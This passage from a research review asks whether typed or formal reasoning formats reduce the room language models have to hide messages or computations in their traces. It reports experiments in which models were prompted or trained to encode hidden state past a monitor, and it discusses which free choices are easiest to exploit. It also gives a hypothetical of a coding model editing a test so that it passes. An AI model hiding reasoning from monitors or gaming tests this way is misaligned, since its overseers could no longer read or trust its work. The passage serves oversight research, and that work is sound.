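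The developer can further reduce the room for hidden information by dropping hints one at a time and keeping only those the prover needs. If a single lemma is enough, a program can try all 65,536 in a fixed order and use the first that works, which leaves the model no choice of lemma. At one second per attempt, this takes at most about 18 hours on one computer. Trying every pair of lemmas would take about 68 years, or 25 days on a thousand computers. But when such a search is practical, the developer doesn't need the untrusted model's hints. The method is therefore most useful for theorems that the trusted prover can't prove alone but can prove with a few hints.

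The prover can be an ordinary search program. Unlike a paraphraser, it never receives the original text, so it can't preserve any code hidden there. But as with other rewriting, the model can still use its own hidden messages unless the developer rebuilds each part of the proof before the model continues.

### Choices that overseers need to see

A rebuilt proof shows that the theorem is true without showing how the model reached it. That may be enough for a mathematician who only wants the result, but the choice of steps is often the best evidence overseers have of what the model is trying to do.

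Suppose a coding model has to make a failing test pass. It can correct the faulty function or change the test. A typed format might accept either step as a valid way to reach "all tests pass". If both are equally likely, the choice has only 1 bit of entropy, but it shows whether the model cheated. A program that replaced both derivations with the same standard one would remove any message hidden in the choice, but it would also hide the cheating from the overseer.

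A single choice of derivation step can carry both open and hidden information. A model might use induction because it suits the problem, and the choice could also be a signal to another copy of the model. A developer who reduces the entropy of the derivation can't tell from the size of the reduction alone which kind of information was lost.

As with canonical forms, overseers can still read the original trace while other systems receive only the rebuilt proof. This doesn't work as well when the model must continue from the rebuilt proof, because it loses its record of which approaches it tried and why it rejected them.

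## Whether models can use the room a format leaves

Counting bounds and entropy ceilings describe what an ideal encoder could do with the free choices in a trace. A language model has to fit the hidden value into text that still serves the task and read it back later, without a separate encoding program. Experiments show that models can already send short hidden messages, but that most models fail when they have to compute with the hidden values.

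In an early demonstration from 2023, Roger and Greenblatt used 2,000 worked examples to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo to encode an election year in its opening sentence. The model used a single hidden value once, whereas reasoning at length would require it to do so repeatedly. Roger and Greenblatt thought hidden reasoning might be very hard to learn because training text almost never contains examples of it. In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues later found that the models of their time had only a rudimentary ability to hide information, although explicit instructions on how to encode it improved their performance markedly.

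### Separating hiding from computing

Schulz and colleagues tested whether models can use hidden values repeatedly. In the full version of their test, a model answers an ordinary request while working through an unrelated side task. It has a rule for recording each intermediate result of the side task in its answer to the request, for example through the formatting of words. It then gives the side-task answer on a separate line, which the researchers remove before a monitor sees the text.

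The tests for the two simpler behaviours each leave out part of this one. In the test for steganographic messaging, the prompt supplies the values. In the test for encoded reasoning, the model has no ordinary request to answer and writes its intermediate results as a string of unrelated words.

In the side tasks, the model tracks a changing state. One is a running total that resets to zero at 2 or 3. Another is a shell game, in which a ball sits under one of five cups and the cups change places. A transformer can compute the running total in parallel without writing anything down, so a correct answer doesn't prove that it used its hidden trace. The shell game resists this shortcut when the sequence is long enough.

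The researchers also measured each model's accuracy on the side task with no written reasoning. A hidden trace helped only if accuracy exceeded this baseline. The monitor, GPT-5-mini, scored each answer from 1 to 10 on whether it contained anything that didn't serve the request, and a score of 3 or less counted as covert. At least 94 percent of ordinary answers scored that low, compared with at most 4 percent of answers that openly began with digits or irrelevant words. The monitor didn't have the encoding rules, and one that did could have decoded the formatting directly.

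Schulz and colleagues switched off the models' reasoning traces and tested their ordinary output, because models have limited control over their traces. They also told or trained the models to hide information. The results therefore show what models can learn to do, but not how often they would do it unprompted.

### Prompted models

In July 2026, Schulz and colleagues gave eight leading models an encoding rule and two worked examples. Several could hide ten supplied values accurately without arousing suspicion. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, recorded 87 percent of the values correctly with an average suspicion score of 1.2. Each value was one of five options, so the whole message contained about 23 bits.

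When the models had to compute the values themselves, they were accurate or covert, but almost never both. They typically recorded the first few values correctly and the rest no more accurately than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out the first few states internally and then wrote them down, which would be messaging rather than reasoning. In the shell game, steganographic reasoning raised no model's accuracy above its baseline, and encoded reasoning raised only GPT-5.5's.

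*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) reached a similar result with a stricter test. Five Claude and GPT models had to solve arithmetic problems, equations or mazes while answering an unrelated question. Karpov adjusted the difficulty so that each model solved nearly all the problems with open reasoning but few without it. A trial counted as a success only if the hidden answer was right, the monitor detected nothing, and the model failed the same problem both when it answered immediately and when it first wrote 400 full stops. The test included the full stops because even meaningless tokens give a transformer more room to compute.

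The success rate was at most 11 percent in all 18 combinations of model and task, and zero in most of them. The full stops helped more than covert reasoning did. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 128 problems with the full stops but not with covert reasoning, and none with covert reasoning but not with the full stops. For GPT-5.4-mini, the counts were 14 and 11.

The models did better when Karpov supplied the values. In sequences totaling four digits, Claude Opus 4.5 recorded 92 percent of the numbers correctly and got the whole sequence right in 54 percent of trials. Accuracy per number fell to 79 percent at eight digits, 46 percent at ten and 12 percent at fifty. Averaged over all lengths, this accuracy rose from 43 percent for Claude Opus 4 to 55 percent for Opus 4.5.

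Some failures reflect unwillingness rather than inability. Claude Opus 4.7 refused to hide even a message it was given, so Karpov left the model out of the reasoning test. Some other models refused or ignored the instruction. Claude models also often refused in Schulz and colleagues' tests.

Higher accuracy on the side task can also be misleading. Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 tracked a hidden state slightly better when told to encode it subtly. OpenAI has since retired that model, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the test on seven models of similar ability. Two improved by 12.1 and 8.5 percentage points, but about half of the gain came from the encoding instructions explaining the side task more fully than the baseline prompt did. In a larger follow-up, advantages of 5.3 and 3.7 points remained, but the values recorded in the text were no more accurate than chance,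 so the instruction had apparently helped the models without their using the code.

### Trained models

Training can overcome refusals and teach skills that a prompt doesn't bring out. Schulz and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model. The main task was a maths problem, and the side task had five steps, each with two possible states. They rewarded the model for each value it recorded correctly and penalised it for suspicious text. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging within about 100 training steps, reaching near-perfect accuracy on both.

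The model's accuracy at steganographic reasoning levelled off at 69 percent, measured at step 760, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The model recorded the first state correctly and was close to chance from the third onwards. Knowing the first two states and guessing the other three would score 70 percent, so the plateau is as expected if the model never learned to continue from its own trace. When the model could invent its own encoding, its accuracy at steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 percent, while messaging and encoded reasoning reached at least 98 percent.

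Under reinforcement learning, a model has to find the behaviour before rewards can strengthen it. Supervised training on worked examples removes this obstacle. The table shows how many training steps six models needed to record 95 percent of the values correctly.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
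|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | not within 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | not within 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | not within 21,000 | 1,900 | not within 19,000 |
| Inkling | 1,000 | not within 2,000 | not tested | not tested |

Models that learned steganographic reasoning needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps for it as for messaging. They learned encoded reasoning in at most 200 steps. Size alone didn't determine whether a model learned steganographic reasoning, since Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, made no progress on it in twice as many steps as it had needed for messaging.

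When a model did learn, it could improve abruptly. Qwen first recorded a complete sequence of nine running totals correctly at step 4,300, and it succeeded less than 10 percent of the time until about step 9,500. Its success rate then passed 90 percent within roughly 900 steps. A developer who tested only for complete hidden computations would have seen almost no sign of this ability for most of the training.

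Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is difficult because the model has to do several things at once. Each time it records a value, it has to read the previous value, update it, encode the result and continue an unrelated answer. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only part of this work. The experiments weren't designed to test this explanation, but it fits the one main task on which steganographic reasoning was easy.

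### The knapsack task

A knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Schulz and colleagues told the models to try a series of random packings and keep the best. The answers consist of many similar lines, each with an arbitrary choice of items, and the models encoded the hidden state in those choices.

GPT-5.5 gave the correct side-task answer 92 percent of the time after 24 hidden steps, compared with 46 percent without written reasoning, about the same as guessing. It recorded the state correctly at every step. It needed only a prompt with eight worked examples, but it was the only one of nine models to succeed. The other eight fell to chance accuracy, most within the first few steps.

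With reinforcement learning on a nine-step version of the task, the smaller Qwen model went from chance to 100 percent encoding accuracy in about twenty training steps, and its average suspicion score fell from 3.3 to 1.2. The reward in that run checked every hidden value, which a normal training process wouldn't do, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the run with a reward for only the final side-task answer. The smaller model then stayed near chance for all 40 training steps. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B reached 100 percent by step 30 and learned to record the intermediate states correctly, although it wasn't rewarded for that.

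This result most resembles a real training risk, but it has limits. The prompt had already explained the encoding, so the model only had to learn that using it helped. Its answers were also conspicuous. Their average suspicion score was 5.2 over the run and about 4 at the end, though it was still falling when training stopped.

Schulz and colleagues attribute the difference to the packings being arbitrary. Any packing will do, so the model doesn't have to reason about the main task when it records a state, which makes the problem barely harder than encoded reasoning. They concede that an equally convenient encoding might exist for ordinary text. They also trained only small and mid-sized models with reinforcement learning and tested the leading models only by prompting, so a stronger model trained this way might do better.

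### Whether formal search is similar

Schulz and colleagues did not test any formal language, so applying their result to one is an inference. A proof search does resemble what they tested in some ways. A model may try one lemma, find that it doesn't help, and try another, producing many short attempts in the same format. Each new result also needs a name, and Schulz and colleagues mention variable names as arbitrary choices that monitors should watch in AI agents' transcripts.

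A restricted format might make hidden reasoning easier. If models find hidden reasoning hard because they have to do too much at once, a grammar that fixes most of the wording leaves them more capacity for the hidden task. The format could then reduce the number of bits available while increasing the share that a model can use.

But a model normally tries lemmas that look promising, and choosing one to serve a hidden computation could make the proof harder to find. Such derivation choices require thought about the main task, so they are more like the ordinary text in which most models failed. Choosing names and the order of independent steps is more like the packings.

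If this comparison is right, the choices a model can most easily exploit are often the easiest to take away from it. A program can assign names, and it could choose random packings as well as a model can, though as with other rewriting, it would have to do so while the model is still writing. Failed attempts in a proof search are harder to remove, because their order depends partly on judgment and partly on chance. Repeating the knapsack experiment with typed proof searches, first with names the model chooses and then with assigned ones, would test this.

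### Reading a hidden value back

A model may record correct values in its hidden trace without using them. To test whether a model was using its trace, Schulz and colleagues changed one value in it and let the model continue. If the model was using the trace, the later values should have followed from the changed one. In the two knapsack runs that reinforcement learning had taught successfully, 84 and 71 percent of the later values followed from it.

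When one of the first four values in its trace was changed, the Qwen model that had learned the running total from examples often recomputed the true total, so at most 45 percent of the later values followed the error. When the changed value came later in the trace, between 80 and 95 percent of the values after it followed the error. This suggests that the model could work out three or four steps internally but needed its trace for more. Nemotron-3-Super returned to the correct total more often than it followed the error. Schulz and colleagues describe the evidence that successful models used their traces as good but not conclusive.

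*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined separately how models write encoded messages and how they read them. Three models wrote 7,200 texts under six encoding rules, and each model then tried to decode its own texts. A program independently tried to reconstruct the message from each text. In 168 cases, the program recovered a message that the model had failed to decode.

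The main difficulty was extracting the hidden symbols. GPT-5.4-mini extracted them exactly from 29 of 72 texts by Gemini 3.5 Flash, and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 31, even though both had instructions on where and how to look. Given the correct symbols, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 72 messages and Claude Haiku 4.5 reconstructed 56.

Models reading a hidden message may also guess at it. When Tailor and colleagues changed a single character of a hidden message, Gemini returned the changed message in only 4 of 58 cases and the original in 44. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. In one example, it returned "media" where the text encoded "meeia", which suggests that it relied partly on what would make sense. A model can't guess a running total this way, so success with hidden phrases may overstate how well it could read back a hidden state.

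In 706 texts, 675 of them written by Gemini, the program found messages in patterns of word length or initial letters that the rules hadn't prescribed. On 158 texts with one such pattern, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku recovered one. A monitor from a different model family could therefore miss messages that the writer can read. Using a weaker reader as the Receiver would also distort measures such as the steganographic gap.

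These findings also matter for testing paraphrasers and canonicalizers. If a decoder no longer recovers a message after one of these tools rewrites the text, the message may be gone or just harder to extract. Tailor and colleagues recommend checking the text itself as well as the decoder's answer.

### Bits for a signal and bits for a computation

A signal to another system can be as short as one bit. The sender needs to write it only once but can repeat it to guard against mistakes.

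A hidden computation has to store its state and read it back at every step, or at least every few steps if the model can do some of them internally. Recording a state with S possible values at each of T steps takes

T × log₂ S bits.

Ten steps of the shell game take about 23 bits, and the 24-step knapsack test takes 24. A more useful hidden computation would need a larger state. One with 50 bits of state and 40 steps would take 2,000 bits, or 500 if the model wrote down the state only every fourth step. At Roger and Greenblatt's rate of 3 bits per kilobyte after paraphrasing, 500 bits would need about 167 kilobytes of text.

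Errors are also more damaging to a computation. Suppose a model misreads a one-bit state 5 percent of the time, independently at each step. After 24 steps, it has the right final state only

(1 + 0.9²⁴) / 2 ≈ 54 percent

of the time, barely better than guessing. A one-bit signal with the same error rate, sent three times and decided by majority, arrives correctly more than 99 percent of the time. A model could repeat the state at every step too, but that would triple the bits it needs.

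Reducing hidden capacity to a few bits per trace would thus prevent most hidden computation but still leave room for a signal. The canonical form of the four-number sum still has up to 3.9 bits of hidden capacity, enough for a yes-or-no message. The total for a trace also may not show how the bits are distributed. A format that leaves one free yes-or-no choice on each line has very little capacity by most measures, but the knapsack runs with two states used no more than that.

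## What restricting the format costs

A restricted format helps overseers only if models can solve problems in it and don't do their real reasoning somewhere else. Since 2024, researchers have argued about whether such formats make models less accurate, mostly based on tests with JSON. In most of those tests, the models still reasoned in English, so the results provide little evidence about typed or formal reasoning.

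### English inside JSON

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by comparing plain-text answers with answers in JSON and similar formats. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K problems that each of four models solved. In the last column, the prompt also specified two fields, one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

| Model | Plain text | JSON, any fields | JSON, prescribed fields |
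|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 |

These losses came from format instructions alone, without a mask. Some may reflect syntax errors rather than worse reasoning, since 60 percent of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON answers to these problems had parsing errors.

On another task, joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse when OpenAI's software forced it to produce valid JSON. Every response put the answer before the reasoning, so the reasoning could not inform the answer. GPT-4o-mini, with a newer feature that enforces a full schema, did better. It scored 91.7 percent on GSM8K, compared with 94.6 percent in plain text, and gained 3 points on the last-letter task.

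Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of the instructions from the effect of the mask by running the same prompts with and without the mask. Across six open-weight models, the instructions lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and the mask lowered it by another 1.6. The instructions did not lower average accuracy for three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. But GPT-5.4-nano did far worse when a mask enforced formats other than JSON, losing 59 points on competition mathematics in XML. A model that performs well in JSON may therefore perform poorly in a new grammar designed for reasoning.

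Other researchers doubt that format matters much. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open-weight models and found that masking preserved or improved accuracy when the prompt and the expected format stayed the same. The largest gains, up to 17.4 percent, came from masks that also excluded impossible answers, such as a five-letter answer to a question about four names.

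They also prove that masking can't make a correct answer less likely, provided the format allows that answer. However, the proof treats the reasoning trace as fixed and masks only the answer. They show that masking the reasoning can make a correct answer either more or less likely. Their one test of this kind only forced traces to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered one model's score by 6.6 percent on a set of competition problems.

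In the JSON experiments, the reasoning field accepts any string, so it can carry about as much hidden information as plain English.

Removing that field creates a different problem. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) points out that a small model may need to write down partial results, and that a rigid schema can push them into field names, strings and lists meant for other software. An overseer might then find working notes where nobody expects reasoning.

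### Free reasoning before a constrained answer

Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by letting models reason freely first and format the answer afterwards. In *CRANE*, Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) give a theoretical reason to expect this. If a grammar allows only a finite set of final answers, the model has to produce its answer in a bounded number of steps, however long the problem is. A transformer with a fixed number of layers then can't solve some problems that it could solve with written reasoning, such as deciding whether a network of one-way links contains a route from one point to another. This result depends on a widely believed conjecture about computational complexity.

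Banerjee and colleagues also prove that adding rules for intermediate steps to the grammar removes the limitation. The steps in their proof are symbols that record the state of a simple computer, so the limitation is not a reason to prefer English. In principle, a strict format can support any computation that fits in a trace of reasonable length. But the proof constructs a special model for each computation, so it doesn't show that existing models can reason this way.

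CRANE, a method for existing models, lets the model reason in free text but makes it write formulas under a grammar. The grammar applies from the moment the model writes an opening marker until it writes the closing one. On word problems with variables in place of numbers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave a correct formula for 29 percent under the grammar alone, 29 percent with free reasoning and 38 percent with CRANE. The larger QwQ-32B scored 38, 43 and 46 percent, in the same order. Part of CRANE's advantage over free reasoning came from fewer syntax errors.

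The free part of such a hybrid brings back the hidden capacity of free text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote about 27 tokens per problem under the grammar alone and about 159 with CRANE. At 0.6 bits per token, the lowest rate Pang and Bai measured for free text, the additional 132 tokens would have about 80 bits of entropy. Those tokens can influence the final formula even if a reader receives only the formula.

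In a second test, Banerjee and colleagues had models translate English into formulas for a logic prover, and even the grammar for this task allowed free-text reasoning in comments. Recent designs still leave the reasoning trace unconstrained. For example, *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) applies its mask only after the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

### How masking distorts whole outputs

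Masking one token at a time has another drawback, which also affects estimates of entropy. The mask checks whether a token can lead to a valid output, but not how likely the model is to go on to produce one. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with a grammar that accepts 17 strings: 00000 and every five-digit binary string that begins with 1. They asked a model for a binary string ending in 1. It complied about 90 percent of the time without a mask and 30 percent with one, because whenever the masked model began with 0, the grammar forced it to output 00000.

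The correct target is the model's own distribution restricted to valid outputs. For a valid output w, that is

Q(w) = P(w) / (total probability of all valid outputs).

To sample from Q one token at a time, the software must multiply each candidate token's probability by c, the chance that the model would produce a valid output if it wrote freely after that token. Ordinary masking replaces c with 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely.

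This doesn't contradict Nguyen and colleagues' proof. Masking never makes a valid string less likely than in the unmasked model, but it can give most of the extra probability to bad valid strings. The unmasked model's 90 percent also included many strings of other lengths, which the grammar forbids. Those answers would count as wrong anyway in a test that requires a format, but excluding a good argument from a reasoning trace because it doesn't fit the grammar is a real loss.

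The distortion can make entropy look too low or too high. Suppose a model writes five binary digits and assigns 0 and 1 equal probability each time. Under Park and colleagues' grammar, Q gives each of the 17 strings the same probability, so its entropy is log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 16 strings 1/32, so the entropy is only 3 bits.

As an example of the opposite error, suppose a grammar allows only 00000 and 11111. The model is equally likely to begin with either digit, but after a 1 it completes 11111 with probability 0.99, and after a 0 it completes 00000 with probability 0.01. Q has an entropy of 0.08 bits, while masking gives a distribution with an entropy of 1 bit.

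Entropy computed from masked probabilities is correct for a system that samples by masking, but it is a poor guide to how predictable the model would be under a different sampler or after training on the format. A comparison between English and a formal language could therefore partly reflect differences in the decoding software. An overseer who checks traces against expected frequencies also has to compute those frequencies with the same sampler, or honest traces will look suspicious. The counting bound doesn't depend on the sampler, since the grammar allows 17 strings under either method.

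Sampling from Q takes a lot of computation. The simplest way is to let the model write freely and discard every invalid output, which can take impractically long under a strict grammar. Park and colleagues' method starts with ordinary masking, records how much probability led to invalid outputs, and corrects c after each sample. It converges to Q, but Banerjee and colleagues note that it needs many samples per prompt. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) instead learns an approximate correction from 1,000 free completions per grammar, using only the parser's information about the text so far.

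### Reasoning in short words and emojis

In a one-week training project described on an online forum, researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to reason only in rhyme, in short words, with a small vocabulary or in numbers. The tasks were arithmetic problems and questions that require combining several facts. The researchers deleted any text that broke the rule, then measured the models' accuracy on a scale where 0 is their accuracy with no written reasoning and 100 is their accuracy with free reasoning.

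Models did better with almost every kind of restricted reasoning than with no reasoning. The exception was reasoning in numbers, which the researchers tried only on the factual questions. When reasoning this way, models often gave an intermediate number as the final answer. The constraints affected the two models very differently, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

According to the paper, deleting text in the middle of a trace probably disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the constraint. The scores may therefore understate what the models could do in a format they followed perfectly. The alternative was to mark an answer wrong if its trace broke the rule anywhere, which would have penalized traces that mostly complied.

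To test whether the forbidden text was helping the model, they also had the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B solve GSM8K problems while reasoning only in emojis, with and without a mask. Emoji reasoning beat no reasoning, at least before they excluded responses they couldn't parse. The mask made almost no difference, so the model's occasional lapses into ordinary text hadn't helped it.

A gain under such restrictions may arise because the format carries the reasoning openly, as when a model represents five apples with five apple emojis, or because the tokens give the model more room to compute, whatever they are. The researchers found only a few traces of open reasoning and favor the second explanation. They also found that both large models did better when the prompt appeared several times, which adds tokens but no information. Karpov's models likewise solved some additional problems after writing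 400 full stops.

If the second explanation is right, a restricted trace can help a model even if an overseer can learn nothing from it. Measures of hidden capacity wouldn't detect this, because 400 compulsory full stops have zero entropy. The computation takes place in the layers above each token and doesn't pass through the text, although a long enough chain of serial steps would still have to.

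A developer could distinguish the two explanations by replacing each restricted trace with the same number of meaningless tokens. If accuracy stayed the same, the trace wasn't carrying the reasoning. The project didn't include this test. Another possibility mentioned in the project is that an instruction to reason improves answers regardless of what the model then writes.

Rewarding a format can also produce traces without visible reasoning. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers and for reasoning in emojis, it learned to repeat the emojis from the example in its prompt.

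### How much reasoning can be typed

The typed format in Perrier's experiment requires every step to name a rule, so repeated emojis would fail. Perrier had GPT-5 attempt 199 GSM8K problems three times each and checked the results at two levels. The relaxed check required a typed path from the premises to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30 percent of the steps. The strict check required valid inputs for 80 percent of the steps, consistent units in 80 percent of the calculations, and an overall consistency check.

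At least one attempt passed the relaxed check for 70 percent of the problems and the strict check for 56 percent. Of the attempts that passed the relaxed check, 87 percent were correct, compared with 41 percent of those that failed it. Perrier reports a ceiling of 40 to 60 percent on complete typing and attributes it to implicit steps, leaps of common sense and computation that doesn't break down into parts. Perrier designed the types for school problems about quantities like these, so results would probably be worse in other subjects.

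The accuracy figures should be treated with caution. The typed method solved 69.8 percent of the problems and the baseline 19.6 percent, but the baseline gave answers without reasoning. Tam and colleagues' results suggest that reasoning in English would have done better, since GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, reached 94.6 percent on GSM8K in plain text. The published counts also include 1,200 attempts, about twice the 597 expected from three attempts at each of 199 problems.

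Accuracy fell further, from 69.8 to 48.9 percent, when Perrier replaced light structural rules with a rigid grammar. This result counts against using strict formats to limit hidden information, though GPT-5 had no special training in this format.

Perrier also compared the typed programs with the model's reasoning in ordinary language. Every operation matched a line of that reasoning in 43 percent of cases, and fewer than half of the operations did in 19 percent. Perrier acknowledges that even a typed trace may not cause the model's answer.

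### Judgements with no formal statement

A proof checker can't check whether its formal premises describe the situation correctly. In Banerjee and colleagues' translation test, 86 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's outputs under CRANE were valid input for the prover, but only 46 percent were correct translations, so 40 percent had valid syntax but the wrong meaning. A better translator would make fewer such mistakes, but the checker still wouldn't catch the rest.

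Some judgements have no agreed formal statement, such as whether a source is trustworthy, an apology sounds sincere, or a user would mind losing a file. A model can write `WouldNotMind(user, deletion)` as a premise, and a checker will accept every step that follows from it. But the proof doesn't show how the model decided that the premise is true, which was the difficult part. Perrier's format allows such premises through a rule called Assume, which turns any proposition into a hypothesis.

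A developer can handle premises that rest on the model's judgement in three ways. Forbidding them rules out most everyday tasks. Accepting them without support leaves the reasoning behind them hidden inside the model. Asking the model to explain them in English brings back the freedom of wording that the format was supposed to remove. When a model is about to delete a user's files, that explanation is the part of the trace an overseer most needs to read.
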